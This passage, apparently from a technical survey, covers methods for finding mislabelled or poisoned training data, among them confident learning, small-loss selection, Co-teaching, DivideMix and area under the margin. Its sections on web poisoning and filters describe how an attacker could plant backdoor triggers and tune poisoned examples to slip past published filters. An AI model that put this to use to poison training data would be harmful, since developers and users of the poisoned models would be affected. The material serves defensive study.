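| Dog | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Fox | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The two off-diagonal entries are photos 3 and 8. To estimate the overall error rate, the method scales each row up to the number of photos with that label, so the "dog" row adds up to 3 instead of 2. It then divides by the total, which gives two errors in nine, or 22%.

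Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 after changing 20% of the labels. It found 86% of the wrong labels, with a precision of 67%. In a training set of 50,000 images, it would catch about 8,600 wrong labels and flag about 4,200 correct ones, a false-positive rate of about 11%. Removing all the flagged images still raised the accuracy of a network trained on the rest from 78.4% to 91.1%. With 40% of the labels wrong, cleaning raised accuracy from 60.2% to 86.7%. With 70% wrong, it raised accuracy only from 27.0% to 32.4%, presumably because the predictions were too poor to identify the errors.

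The method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, which isn't the case for instance-dependent noise. Backdoors cause a different problem. If an attacker plants 500 images with a trigger and a false label, each of the four models trains on about 375 of them. Each model may well learn the trigger and confidently predict the false label for the other 125, which then look correctly labelled.

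### Errors in standard test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. They then showed the flagged examples, or a random sample of them for the two largest datasets, to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Five workers saw each example, which counted as an error if fewer than three agreed with the given label.

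On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged examples. The researchers estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%, which could be higher because nobody checked the unflagged examples. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million doodles. In ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 validation images. A majority agreed on a different single label for only about half of those errors. Other images showed two of the listed objects or left the workers divided.

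Many of the false alarms were unusual but correctly labelled pictures, such as an aeroplane photographed from inside its cockpit. Using high loss to detect labelling errors has the same weakness.

Checks outside this study give mixed support. In ImageNet's training set, the 2019 paper found a real problem in 58% of 500 flagged images, although that figure includes images with several valid labels and cases where classes overlap. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) used CIFAR-10H, which records how people's labels were split for each CIFAR-10 test image. The errors that people recognised did not match well with those that confident learning suggested. The evidence that about half of confident learning's flags are right therefore comes largely from its own developers.

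### Why rare poison is hard to isolate

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, also depends on how common errors are. In CIFAR-10's test set, where real errors are rare, the workers confirmed only 54 of 275 flags, or 20%. Precision had been 67% in the experiment where 20% of the training labels were deliberately changed. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but a filter that wrongly flags a small share of clean examples will always have lower precision when almost all examples are clean.

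Poisoned web documents may be far rarer than label errors. Suppose 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, and a filter catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of the clean documents. The filter would miss two or three poisoned documents and flag about a million clean ones, so only about one in 4,000 flagged documents would be poisoned.

Deleting everything the filter flags would probably protect the model, since the two or three poisoned documents it misses are too few for the attacks described earlier. But the developer would not learn whether there had been an attack, because a clean corpus would also produce about a million flags, give or take a thousand by chance, and 248 extra would not stand out.

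Requiring several filters to agree would help a great deal if their mistakes were independent.

| Filters that must agree | Poisoned documents flagged | Clean documents flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 248 | 1,000,000 | 0.025% |
| Two | 245 | 10,000 | 2.4% |
| Three | 243 | 100 | 71% |

Different filters make some of the same mistakes. A perplexity filter may flag a page in a rare dialect as unusual, and a quality classifier may rate it as poor, while poisoned text written in fluent prose may pass both.

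A filter that correctly classifies 99% of poisoned documents and 99% of clean ones is better than most. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best recent figures, for a filter on pairs of images and text. Across 19 attack set-ups, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. At those rates, a corpus of 100 million examples, 250 of them poisoned, would lose 5.4 million clean examples and keep four poisoned ones. The filter also removed data from corpora that contained no poison.

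### An attacker who knows the filter

A filter can do well in tests because the attacks used were not designed to evade it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, argued that defenders should expect more careful attackers. An attacker who knows which examples a filter accepts can search among them for the most damaging ones. The filter therefore protects the model only if nothing it accepts can do much harm.

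"Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses" tests whether filtering out unusual examples before training protects linear classifiers, which add up weighted features to sort items into two classes. The attacker could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data, and the defender discarded the most unusual 5% of each class. The five filters measured unusualness by distance from the centre of the class, distance from the nearest neighbours, training loss and similar measures. They stopped all the existing attacks tested, but the paper's new attacks raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on a set of spam and ordinary emails, and from 12% to 29% on film reviews.

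Clustering the poisoned examples defeats some filters. A nearest-neighbour filter discards isolated points, but each point in a tight cluster has close neighbours. Clustering also lowers the loss on the poisoned points, because a model that fits one point in the cluster fits them all. Koh and colleagues proved that, for common linear models and a fixed filter of a suitable shape, clustering need not weaken the attack, because two distinct points, one per class and repeated as often as necessary, can do as much as any more varied set.

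Filters that remove points far from the centre of their class resist attacks that cluster poisoned points together, because poisoning 3% of the data can hardly move the centre. But a stable centre also makes the filter's cutoff predictable, so the attacker can look for the most damaging point just inside it.

Later work found the same weakness elsewhere. Filters that use a network's internal representations often rely on the assumption that poisoned examples lie far from clean ones, and *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) attributes the weakness to this assumption.

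The experiments differ greatly from an attack on web text. To poison three per cent of 100 million documents, an attacker would need three million pages. Koh and colleagues also gave the attacker the clean data, the test set and details of the training procedure, which nobody outside a company is likely to have. Their poisoned emails and reviews were lists of word counts that did not have to form sentences. They measured damage to overall accuracy, whereas a backdoor leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged and needs far fewer examples.

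Clustering poisoned examples is also less useful to an attacker on the web, because deduplication removes nearly identical pages. The attacker could reword each page, similar to how Koh and colleagues suggest adding small random changes to repeated points. But a perplexity filter or quality classifier usually learns from separate reference text, so planted pages cannot shift its boundary, however many there are.

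The search for harmful examples that the filter would accept carries over better. A fixed boundary is easier to search, and the developers of open corpora publish their filters, so anyone can score a page before posting it. A backdoor also leaves the attacker a lot of freedom, because the documents need the trigger and the unwanted response but can otherwise be ordinary prose. The filter then mainly limits which responses are easy to plant, since fluent opinions pass more easily than gibberish.

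Furukawa and Oprea's planted examples got past most filters even though the attack had not been tuned to evade them. Li and colleagues designed TraceGuard to be harder to evade by having it look for features that an attack needs, such as a phrase that recurs across otherwise different pictures. Removing the repetition should also weaken the attack. But some attacks designed with full knowledge of TraceGuard escaped detection, so its average of 98.4% is not a safe estimate of how much it would catch from an attacker who had studied it.

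## Selecting examples with small loss

Once training starts, a developer can measure the new model's loss on each example, which was not possible at the screening stage. Small-loss selection uses this loss to choose examples, so it needs no separate filter and, in its basic form, no trusted labels. But the selection has to happen before the model memorizes the wrong labels.

### Why random errors have a high loss at first

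Suppose a ten-class image set has 40% symmetric noise. Early in training, a network may recognise dogs but be unable to tell one dog picture from another, so it predicts roughly the same probabilities for all of them. Average loss is lowest when these probabilities match the label frequencies, which are 0.6 for "dog" and 0.044 for each of the other nine classes. A correctly labelled dog then has a loss of −ln 0.6, or 0.51, and a mislabelled one has a loss of 3.1. The gap is wide even though the network has trained on the wrong labels from the start. It closes later, when the network learns details that distinguish individual pictures, such as an unusual background, and can fit each label separately.

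The same calculation shows why consistent errors are harder to find. If 45% of the dogs are labelled "cat", the best shared prediction is 0.55 for "dog" and 0.45 for "cat", so the loss is 0.60 for the correctly labelled dogs and 0.80 for the mislabelled ones. Ordinary differences between pictures could easily hide a gap of 0.2.

### Evidence for the memorization effect

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski et al., 2017) is the usual reference for the memorization effect. It reported that networks fit easy examples first and harder ones in later epochs (passes through the training data).

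Baygorrea and Gomes have since measured the timing in a small network with two hidden layers, which they trained on MNIST digits for 200 epochs. They gave some digits random wrong labels and recorded the network's predictions for those digits after each epoch.

| Wrong labels | Mislabelled digits for which the network predicted the true class at epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy after 200 epochs |
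|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

At epoch 5, the network predicted the wrong training label for at most 3% of the mislabelled digits. That share reached 10% around epochs 10 to 12, 50% around epochs 18 to 23, and at least 96% by the end of training. Test accuracy was highest between epochs 3 and 6, before memorization began.

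The loss was an excellent detector of mislabelled digits for a short time. Baygorrea and Gomes measured this by the chance that a randomly chosen mislabelled digit has a higher loss than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With 80% of the labels wrong, this chance was 0.977 for losses averaged over the first 10 epochs, but only 0.722 over the first 50. With 20% wrong, it was above 0.99 over both periods.

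Pair flips gave a worse result. After one epoch with 40% of the labels moved to the next digit, the network predicted the wrong label for 21% of the mislabelled digits, compared with 0.8% for random errors at the same rate. It made the same prediction for many correctly labelled digits of the same class, so it had started to learn the error as a general pattern rather than memorizing individual labels, as the calculation with dogs and cats would suggest.

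Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found that their networks instead fitted wrong answers slightly sooner than correct ones. They trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, and replaced some of the answers with random wrong ones. The result held for both small and large networks and with several optimizers.

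A likely reason is that, until a network has learned the rule for addition, a correct answer is no easier to learn than a wrong one. Learning that 5 + 7 is 12 does not help with 5 + 8 unless the network has also learned how the two are related. In these experiments, the networks usually memorized the whole training set long before they could answer new questions, so they did not learn correct answers sooner than wrong ones.

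Liu and Lu attribute the wrong answers' lead to their training procedure, which used the entire training set for every update. When few answers are wrong, an update can reduce the loss per example more for the wrong answers than for the correct ones. Most training uses small batches, each with different wrong labels, and Liu and Lu expect the effect to weaken or disappear in that case.

They also report the effect on MNIST, but chance could explain that result. After one update, with 20% of the labels wrong, the network's predictions matched 10.75% of the wrong labels and only 2.89% of the correct ones. Suppose the network predicted the true class for 2.89% of digits, mislabelled or not. The other 97.11% of its predictions would be spread over nine wrong classes, so a random wrong label would match 97.11/9, or 10.8%, of the time, even if the network had learned nothing about the wrong labels.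 After the second update, it matched 48% of the correct labels and 6% of the wrong ones.

Chance cannot explain the arithmetic result in the same way, because a random match is much rarer with 113 classes. The result shows that small-loss selection depends on the task as well as the kind of error. Clean examples need to share patterns that the network can learn quickly, as they do in most photographs but not in every problem with a hidden rule.

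### Trimmed loss

The simplest way to use this gap is to train only on the examples that the model fits best. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, express this as a single objective. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the total loss over all *n* examples. Trimmed loss also chooses a subset *S* that contains a fixed fraction α of the examples:

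minimise, over θ and over every *S* of size α*n*, the sum of the losses *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*<sub>i</sub>) for the examples *s*<sub>i</sub> in *S*.

There are far too many subsets to try them all, and finding the exact answer is difficult even for a straight-line fit. Shen and Sanghavi therefore alternate between the two choices:

1. Train a model on all the data.
2. Compute the loss of every example, and keep the fraction α with the lowest losses.
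3. Train the model again on those examples only.
4. Return to step 2, with all the original examples as candidates again, and repeat for a set number of rounds.

A model with one parameter shows how selecting examples with small loss can correct its own early mistakes. Suppose five measurements of the same length are 9, 10, 11, 20 and 30, and the last two are wrong. The model is a single estimate of the length, and the loss is the squared distance from it. Each round keeps the three values with the smallest loss and averages them to get the next estimate. The first estimate is the average of all five values, 16. The closest values are 10, 11 and 20, so the first round keeps a wrong measurement and drops a good one. The new estimate is 13.7, and the closest values to it are 9, 10 and 11. The estimate then moves to 10 and stays there. If each round kept four values, at least one would always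 be wrong, and the estimate would settle at 12.5.

Shen and Sanghavi proved that the alternation works for linear models under these conditions:

- The correct output is a weighted sum of known features plus random measurement noise.
- The errors are in the outputs only, so every input is correct.
- The kept fraction α is smaller than the fraction of clean examples, which itself has to be above a certain threshold.
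- There are enough examples for the number of features, and every large subset is varied enough to determine the weights.

The wrong outputs can then take any values. With high probability, each round at least halves the distance between the model's weights and the true ones, apart from an error that depends on the measurement noise. Without that noise, ten rounds would reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its original size. With a lot of noise, some error remains however much data there is.

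The first condition excludes most neural networks, because they learn their features from the corrupted data. The second excludes an attacker who alters the inputs, as in most backdoor attacks, although Shen and Sanghavi also tested the method on backdoors.

The evidence for networks is experimental. On CIFAR-10, Shen and Sanghavi trained a network for eight rounds, restarting from random parameters each time. They stopped the first four rounds early, before the network could memorize much, and ran the last four in full. With half of the labels randomly wrong, accuracy rose from 64.7% to 82.5%, compared with 89.3% for a network trained only on the clean examples. When 40% of the labels were wrong and all the errors in a class had the same false label, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 81.0%, compared with 90.1% for training only on the clean examples.

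The procedure can also remove wrong content from unlabelled data. Shen and Sanghavi trained an image generator on a mixture of 70% handwritten digits and 30% pictures of clothing. After five rounds, 97% of the images the procedure kept were digits.

### One network or two

Trimmed loss retrains a model several times. MentorNet and Co-teaching select examples during a single training run, which takes less compute but makes early mistakes more likely to persist.

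MentorNet, from 2017, uses a second network to choose examples for the one being trained. The second network can learn how to choose by training on examples with trusted labels. Without them, MentorNet follows a fixed rule that favours examples with a low loss. In figures that Shen and Sanghavi collected for CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong, MentorNet reached 88.7% accuracy with 5,000 trusted examples and 77.6% without any. Trimmed loss reached 86.1% without trusted examples, but the two methods used different networks, so the comparison is rough.

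In *Co-teaching*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) explain how a network that selects its own training data can reinforce its mistakes. If it happens to give a mislabelled picture a low loss, it trains on that picture, which lowers the loss further, so it selects the picture again. Meanwhile, it never selects a clean picture with a high loss, so it never learns from it.

Co-teaching tries to break this loop with two networks of the same design that start from different random parameters. In each batch:

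1. Both networks compute the loss of every example.
2. Each selects the fraction *R*(*T*) of the batch with the lowest losses, where *T* is the current epoch.
3. The first network updates its parameters on the second network's selection, and the second updates on the first's.

A mistake by the first network therefore affects the second. The mistake then affects the first network again only if the second also comes to give that picture a low loss. This is less likely because the two networks have learned slightly different things.

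Both networks use almost all the data at first and then discard more of it as the danger of memorization grows. The schedule is

*R*(*T*) = 1 − τ · min(*T*/10, 1),

where τ is the assumed share of wrong labels. With τ = 0.45 and batches of 128, each network selects about 99 examples per batch in epoch 5, and about 70 from epoch 10 onwards.

Han and colleagues compared the method with several others on MNIST. One of these estimates how often each class gets each label (the transition matrix) and uses this to correct the predictions during training. The figures below are test accuracies averaged over the last ten of 200 epochs.

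| Noise | Ordinary training | Matrix correction | MentorNet, no trusted labels | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% pair flips | 56.5% | 0.2% | 80.9% | 87.6% |
| 50% symmetric | 66.1% | 79.6% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| 20% symmetric | 94.1% | 98.8% | 96.7% | 97.3% |

At 20% noise, the correction method did better than Co-teaching, probably because it uses every example while Co-teaching discards a fifth of them. It also did better at this noise rate on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. But the correction method needs a good estimate of the matrix, and with 45% pair flips on MNIST it got nearly every digit wrong.

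For symmetric noise, most of the improvement comes from selection itself. At 50% noise, MentorNet, which uses one network, gained 24 points over ordinary training, and Co-teaching added only 1.3 more. Co-teaching's second network seems to matter more for pair flips, where it was 7 points ahead of MentorNet on MNIST and 14 points ahead on CIFAR-10. Neither method helped much with pair flips on CIFAR-100, where ordinary training reached 32.0%, MentorNet 31.6% and Co-teaching 34.8%.

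Training two networks is not enough without selecting examples by small loss. Han and colleagues also tested Decoupling, which trains two networks on the examples where their predictions differ. The examples it selected were no cleaner than the whole training set, and its accuracy with pair flips was 58.0%.

Averaging over the last ten epochs also understates how well ordinary training can do, since by then the network has memorized many of the errors. Baygorrea and Gomes's network reached 94.8% on MNIST with 60% symmetric noise before its accuracy declined, which is higher than Co-teaching's result at 50%. They chose when to stop using 1,000 held-out digits whose labels were as noisy as the training labels, and at 60% noise this gave an accuracy within half a point of the best. The networks differ, so this does not prove that stopping early is better than Co-teaching, but it takes much less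 computation and a fair comparison should include it.

### Fitting two groups of losses

Co-teaching requires the developer to state in advance how many labels are wrong. DivideMix, from 2020, is meant to estimate this number from the losses. *CA2C*, by Sheng, Sun and colleagues, describes DivideMix as fitting a Gaussian mixture to the losses, in which the sum of two bell curves approximates their distribution. One curve represents the clean examples and the other the mislabelled ones.

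Before each epoch, DivideMix computes the loss of every training example and fits the two curves. Each has a mean μ, a standard deviation σ and a weight *w*, which is its share of the examples. The height of a curve at loss ℓ, before weighting, is

*N*(ℓ; μ, σ) = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π)).

The probability that an example is clean is the weighted height of the low-loss curve at that example's loss, divided by the sum of the weighted heights of both curves at that loss.

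Suppose, using invented numbers, that the low-loss curve has a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.3 and a weight of 0.6, while the high-loss curve has a mean of 2.5, a standard deviation of 0.8 and a weight of 0.4. For an example with a loss of 1.0, the heights of the two curves are 0.332 and 0.086. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.199 and 0.034, so the probability that the label is correct is 0.199/0.233, or 85%. For a loss of 1.5, the same calculation gives 3%.

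DivideMix trains two networks that guide each other. It treats an example as correctly labelled if the estimated probability that its label is correct is above a chosen threshold. For the other examples, it discards the label and trains on the image with a new label based on the networks' predictions.

The weight of 0.4 serves as an estimate of the noise rate, so the developer does not have to supply one. The developer still has to choose the cut-off probability, as Sheng and colleagues point out, and calculating every loss before every epoch takes a lot of computation for a large dataset. The calculation also assumes that the losses form two groups because some labels are right and others wrong. Two curves can be fitted to any set of losses, and on a clean dataset the upper one would represent the difficult examples.

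Sheng and colleagues also object that the paired networks in DivideMix and Co-teaching differ only in their random starting points, so they become more alike as training goes on and the benefit of having two disappears. Their method, CA2C, gives the two networks different tasks. One trains on a short list of plausible labels that the other supplies for each picture. The other learns which classes a picture does not belong to, using labels that the first rates very unlikely. CA2C needs no assumed noise rate, but the developer still sets the length of the list and how many epochs to train before the method starts.

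### Results on real label errors

*Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on data with real errors. One dataset is ANIMAL-10N, the animal photographs that students labelled by hand, with about 8% of the labels wrong. Most of the others come from image searches, which return pictures that belong to none of the classes as well as pictures in the wrong class. Three of these datasets cover types of aircraft, birds and cars, and mini-WebVision has about 66,000 pictures in 50 classes.

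Jo-SNC scores each picture by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the network's prediction and the label. For an ordinary label, which names a single class, this score depends only on the predicted probability of that class, so it ranks pictures in the same order as the loss. Unlike the loss, the score has a fixed maximum, which makes thresholds easier to set. Jo-SNC accepts a picture if either the picture itself or its nearest neighbours appear to be correctly labelled, and it adjusts the threshold for each class during training.

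| Method | ANIMAL-10N | Aircraft, birds and cars (average) | mini-WebVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.4% | 61.9% | – |
| MentorNet | – | – | 63.0% |
| Co-teaching | 80.2% | 80.4% | 63.6% |
| DivideMix | – | 80.4% | 77.3% |
| CA2C | – | 86.4% | – |
| Jo-SNC | 86.2% | 87.1% | 82.6% |

Co-teaching gained more than 18 points on the aircraft, birds and cars but less than one point on ANIMAL-10N. ANIMAL-10N has fewer errors, so there was less to gain. Its classes are also pairs of animals that people confuse, and a network may confuse them too. A test on CIFAR-100 supports the second explanation. With 40% of the labels moved to similar classes, Co-teaching reached 28.4%, against 27.3% for ordinary training. Co-teaching's large gains on symmetric noise therefore poorly predict its value for data that people labelled carefully but imperfectly.

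The newer methods do better on all three, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from better selection. DivideMix, CA2C and Jo-SNC also learn from the suspicious pictures instead of discarding them. Jo-SNC also trains the network to give consistent predictions for altered copies of the same picture, which might improve accuracy even on clean data. Sun and colleagues took most of the results for older methods from earlier papers, whose training procedures may differ. Results also vary between datasets. DivideMix was nearly 14 points ahead of Co-teaching on mini-WebVision, level with it on the average for aircraft, birds and cars, and 2 points behind on birds alone.

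### Choosing the noise rate

In most experiments on Co-teaching, the researchers know the true noise rate because they added the noise themselves, but a developer with real data has to guess it. Han and colleagues tested the effect of wrong guesses on MNIST by setting the assumed rate, τ, to between 0.5 and 1.5 times the true rate.

| Noise | τ at 0.5 times the true rate | 0.75 times | Equal | 1.25 times | 1.5 times |
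|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% pair flips | 66.7% | 77.9% | 87.6% | 97.9% | 69.5% |
| 50% symmetric | 75.9% | 82.0% | 91.3% | 98.6% | 79.4% |
| 20% symmetric | 94.9% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 98.9% | 99.4% |

Co-teaching was never most accurate when given the true noise rate. An estimate that was a quarter too high improved accuracy by 7 to 10 points under heavy noise, and at 20% noise it made Co-teaching as accurate as the correction method. Discarding extra examples probably helps because the losses of clean and mislabelled examples overlap near the cut-off.

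Sun and colleagues raise another objection to keeping a fixed share of each batch, which is that the number of wrong labels varies between batches. With a noise rate of 45%, a batch of 128 has 58 wrong labels on average, but chance alone makes the number vary between about 47 and 69. Co-teaching keeps 70 examples in every case. If 69 labels are wrong, only 59 examples are clean, so at least 11 of the 70 are mislabelled.

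When the estimated noise rate was 1.5 times the true rate, accuracy fell sharply under heavy noise. Han and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training data. The results were close to 70% and 80% and hardly varied between runs, which would also fit networks that had stopped recognising three and two of the ten digits, respectively. This is only speculation, because the paper does not report accuracy for each digit.

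Trimmed loss is also sensitive to the share of examples kept. Shen and Sanghavi normally kept 5 percentage points less than the true clean share. In a small version of MNIST with only 30% of the labels correct, this gave 84.5% accuracy, compared with 80.9% for ordinary training. Keeping 15 points less than the clean share reduced accuracy to 68.0%, which is worse than ordinary training. With 90% of the labels correct, selection did not help at any of the settings they tried.

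A moderate overestimate is therefore safer than an underestimate, but how large it can safely be depends on the noise rate. Confident learning can supply a first estimate of that rate, and accuracy on held-out examples with noisy labels can help correct it. If this accuracy rises and later falls, the network is probably still memorizing errors and τ is too low. If it levels off early at a low value, τ may be too high.

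### Choosing when to start

Selection also needs a warm-up, a period in which the network trains on all the examples. Without one, the losses reflect little more than the random starting parameters, and the network may keep training on the same arbitrary set of examples. If the warm-up is too long, the network memorizes the mislabelled examples, and their losses become as low as those of clean examples. Accuracy on held-out data will then have started to fall before selection begins.

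Co-teaching starts gradually, discarding more examples in each epoch of an initial phase. The length of this phase made little difference on MNIST. With 45% pair flips, Han and colleagues got accuracies of 87.6%, 87.6% and 87.3% when it lasted 5, 10 and 15 epochs. They also tried six schedules in which the discarded share did not grow steadily. Five gave similar results, but one gave only 75.6%, and it is unclear why.

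The number of warm-up epochs that suits one experiment may not suit another. An epoch on MNIST in Baygorrea and Gomes's experiments contained about 235 updates, but an epoch on a dataset ten times as large would have ten times as many. Networks that have already trained on other images also need less time to learn the general patterns. Sun and colleagues use a warm-up of 10 epochs on CIFAR-100, where the network starts from random parameters, and 5 on the aircraft, bird and car images, where it has already trained on ImageNet.

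### Rare and difficult examples

Even with the right noise rate and warm-up, a high loss can mean that an example is unusual rather than mislabelled. Suppose one class makes up 0.1% of a dataset. Until the network can recognise that class, it will give the label a probability of about 0.001, for a loss of 6.9. This is more than twice the loss of the mislabelled dogs in the first example. A rule that discards the examples with the highest loss would remove this class before the errors, so the network would never learn to recognise it.

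Selecting examples with small loss can also discard difficult examples of common classes. If 20% of the labels in a set of 50,000 images are wrong, a developer who follows the advice to overestimate the share of wrong labels by a quarter discards 12,500 images, of which at most 10,000 are mislabelled. The other 2,500 or more are correctly labelled images with unusually high losses, such as animals in odd positions or photographs taken in bad light. Sun and colleagues argue that such images can make a network more robust, and that even mislabelled images are useful once they have a better label.

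Overall accuracy may hide the damage, because a rare class contributes little to the average. Developers can look for it by recording what share of each class the selection keeps. If it keeps 80% of most classes and 5% of one, that one class is either rare and still unlearned or full of wrong labels, and someone has to look at the discarded pictures to find out which. Separate thresholds for each class, as in Jo-SNC, prevent a single cut-off from removing a whole class, but they still remove the hardest pictures within each class.

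## Following each example's loss through training

A mislabelled photograph and an unusual but correctly labelled one can have the same loss in any one epoch, but their losses tend to diverge over several epochs. If a photo of a cat is labelled "dog", training on correctly labelled cats makes the network more likely to classify it as a cat. Its loss therefore rises as the network improves, and falls only when the network memorizes that photo. For an unusual photo of a dog, training on other dogs does little to lower the loss at first, but no other examples consistently push the network towards a different label, so the loss falls late without first climbing very high.

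### Three photographs over five epochs

Suppose a network is learning to tell cats from dogs, and three of its training photos are labelled "dog", but the third shows a cat. The table gives the probability of "dog" that the network assigns to each photo after each epoch, with the loss in brackets. The numbers are invented.

| Photo | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
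| Easy dog | 0.80 (0.22) | 0.95 (0.05) | 0.97 (0.03) | 0.98 (0.02) | 0.99 (0.01) |
| Difficult dog | 0.40 (0.92) | 0.55 (0.60) | 0.45 (0.80) | 0.80 (0.22) | 0.90 (0.11) |
| Cat labelled "dog" | 0.40 (0.92) | 0.10 (2.30) | 0.05 (3.00) | 0.30 (1.20) | 0.90 (0.11) |

The difficult dog and the mislabelled cat have identical losses at epochs 1 and 5, and their losses differ only in the epochs between. The loss at epoch 3 is enough to distinguish them, but with real data nobody knows in advance which epoch to check. Researchers have therefore proposed several ways to summarise the whole sequence of losses.

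| Measure | Easy dog | Difficult dog | Cat labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting events | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Confidence | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Variability | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Area under the margin | 3.26 | 0.64 | −0.84 |

### Forgetting events

A forgetting event occurs when a network that predicted an example's given label stops doing so. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted these events for every training image. Checking every image after every update would take too much computation, so they checked each one only when it came up in a batch.

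With two classes, the network predicts "dog" when the probability of that label is above 0.5. It gets the difficult dog right at epoch 2 and wrong at epoch 3, which is one forgetting event. It first predicts "dog" for the mislabelled cat at epoch 5, the last epoch, so it has no time to forget it. Five epochs are too few for the count to be reliable, and it makes the difficult dog look more suspicious than the mislabelled cat.

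Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and trained a network on the result for 200 epochs. The images that the network forgot most often were mislabelled ones, and it never learned a mislabelled image without forgetting it at least once. Presumably a memorized label depends on details of a single picture, so updates for other pictures easily disturb it. The ranking of images by how often the network forgot them was very stable after 75 epochs.

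But the network also often forgot correctly labelled images with unusual features, and these images can be valuable. On the original CIFAR-10, Toneva and colleagues could remove the 30% of images with the fewest forgetting events and keep about the same accuracy. When they instead removed 5,000 images at a time from different parts of the ranking, accuracy fell more for images with more forgetting events over most of the range. The drop was smaller for the most forgotten images, which suggests that some of them did harm. A developer who removes the most forgotten images therefore loses some of the most useful ones along with the errors. Heavy pixel noise also caused forgetting much like that caused by wrong labels, so a high count could mean that an image is damaged.

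### Confidence and variability

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, use the probability *p*<sub>e</sub> of the given label at the end of each epoch *e*. Over *E* epochs, an example's confidence is the mean of these probabilities and its variability is their standard deviation:

μ = (1/*E*) Σ *p*<sub>e</sub>,  σ = √((1/*E*) Σ (*p*<sub>e</sub> − μ)²).

Plotting confidence against variability gives a map of the dataset. Examples with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn, those with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn, and those with high variability are ambiguous. The maps in the paper come from RoBERTa-large, a language model, trained on questions about the meaning of short texts. Many hard-to-learn examples were mislabelled. One says that Amy's handwriting is meticulous and Cynthia's is sloppy because one of them is careless,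 and the dataset gives the careless one as Amy instead of Cynthia.

This map would wrongly place the mislabelled cat among the ambiguous examples, because the network memorized it at epoch 5, which raised its variability to 0.30, the highest of the three. Over the first four epochs, its confidence is 0.21 and its variability is 0.14, which would put it closer to the hard-to-learn corner. The map is therefore more useful for finding label errors if it covers only the epochs before memorization.

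Hard-to-learn examples aren't always errors, either. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the hardest third of WinoGrande, the set that contains the handwriting question. It scored 77.9% on the validation questions, compared with 73.3% for a model trained on a random third and 79.7% for one trained on the full set. If most of the hardest third had been mislabelled, the first model should have done worse than the second. WinoGrande's builders had checked its labels carefully, so it contained fewer errors. A developer who discarded the hardest third would mostly have lost good examples.

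### Area under the margin

The loss depends only on the probability of the given label, so it can't distinguish an undecided network from one that strongly favours another class. Suppose there are ten possible classes and an example's given label has a probability of 0.05, for a loss of 3.0. An undecided network might spread the remaining 0.95 evenly over the other nine classes, at 0.106 each. If the example is mislabelled, the network may instead put 0.94 on the true class.

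The margin captures this difference. It is the network's raw score, or logit, for the given label minus the highest logit among the other classes. This equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities, so the margin is ln(0.05/0.106) = −0.75 for the undecided network and ln(0.05/0.94) = −2.93 for the one that favours another class.

The area under the margin (AUM) is an example's average margin over the epochs. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) because the margin varies erratically from epoch to epoch. In their example, the margins of a clean and a mislabelled image cross several times during training, but the running averages stay apart after the first few epochs.

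A developer still needs a cut-off, and the right one differs between datasets. Pleiss and colleagues find it by mislabelling some examples on purpose:

1. Add a fake class to the *c* real ones, and move a random 1/(*c* + 1) of the training examples into it. For 45,000 images in ten classes, that is about 4,090 images.
2. Train until the first drop in the learning rate, and compute the AUM of every example.
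3. Set the cut-off at the 99th percentile of the fake class's AUM values, so that 99% of the fake class lies below it.
4. Flag every other example at or below the cut-off.
5. Repeat with different images in the fake class, to judge the ones used in the first run.

The images in the fake class have nothing in common that would justify their label, so the network can learn the label only by memorizing the images, as with random errors. Stopping early also matters. In the invented example, the AUM gap between the difficult dog and the mislabelled cat falls from 1.84 over four epochs to 1.48 over five, and it would keep shrinking as the network became sure of both labels.

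The next table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ordinary training, training after removing the flagged images, and training on only the correctly labelled images.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Flagged images removed | Correct labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, random | 56.7% | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| 80%, random | 16.6% | 54.4% | 87.4% |
| 20%, moved to the next class | 76.3% | 89.7% | 90.8% |
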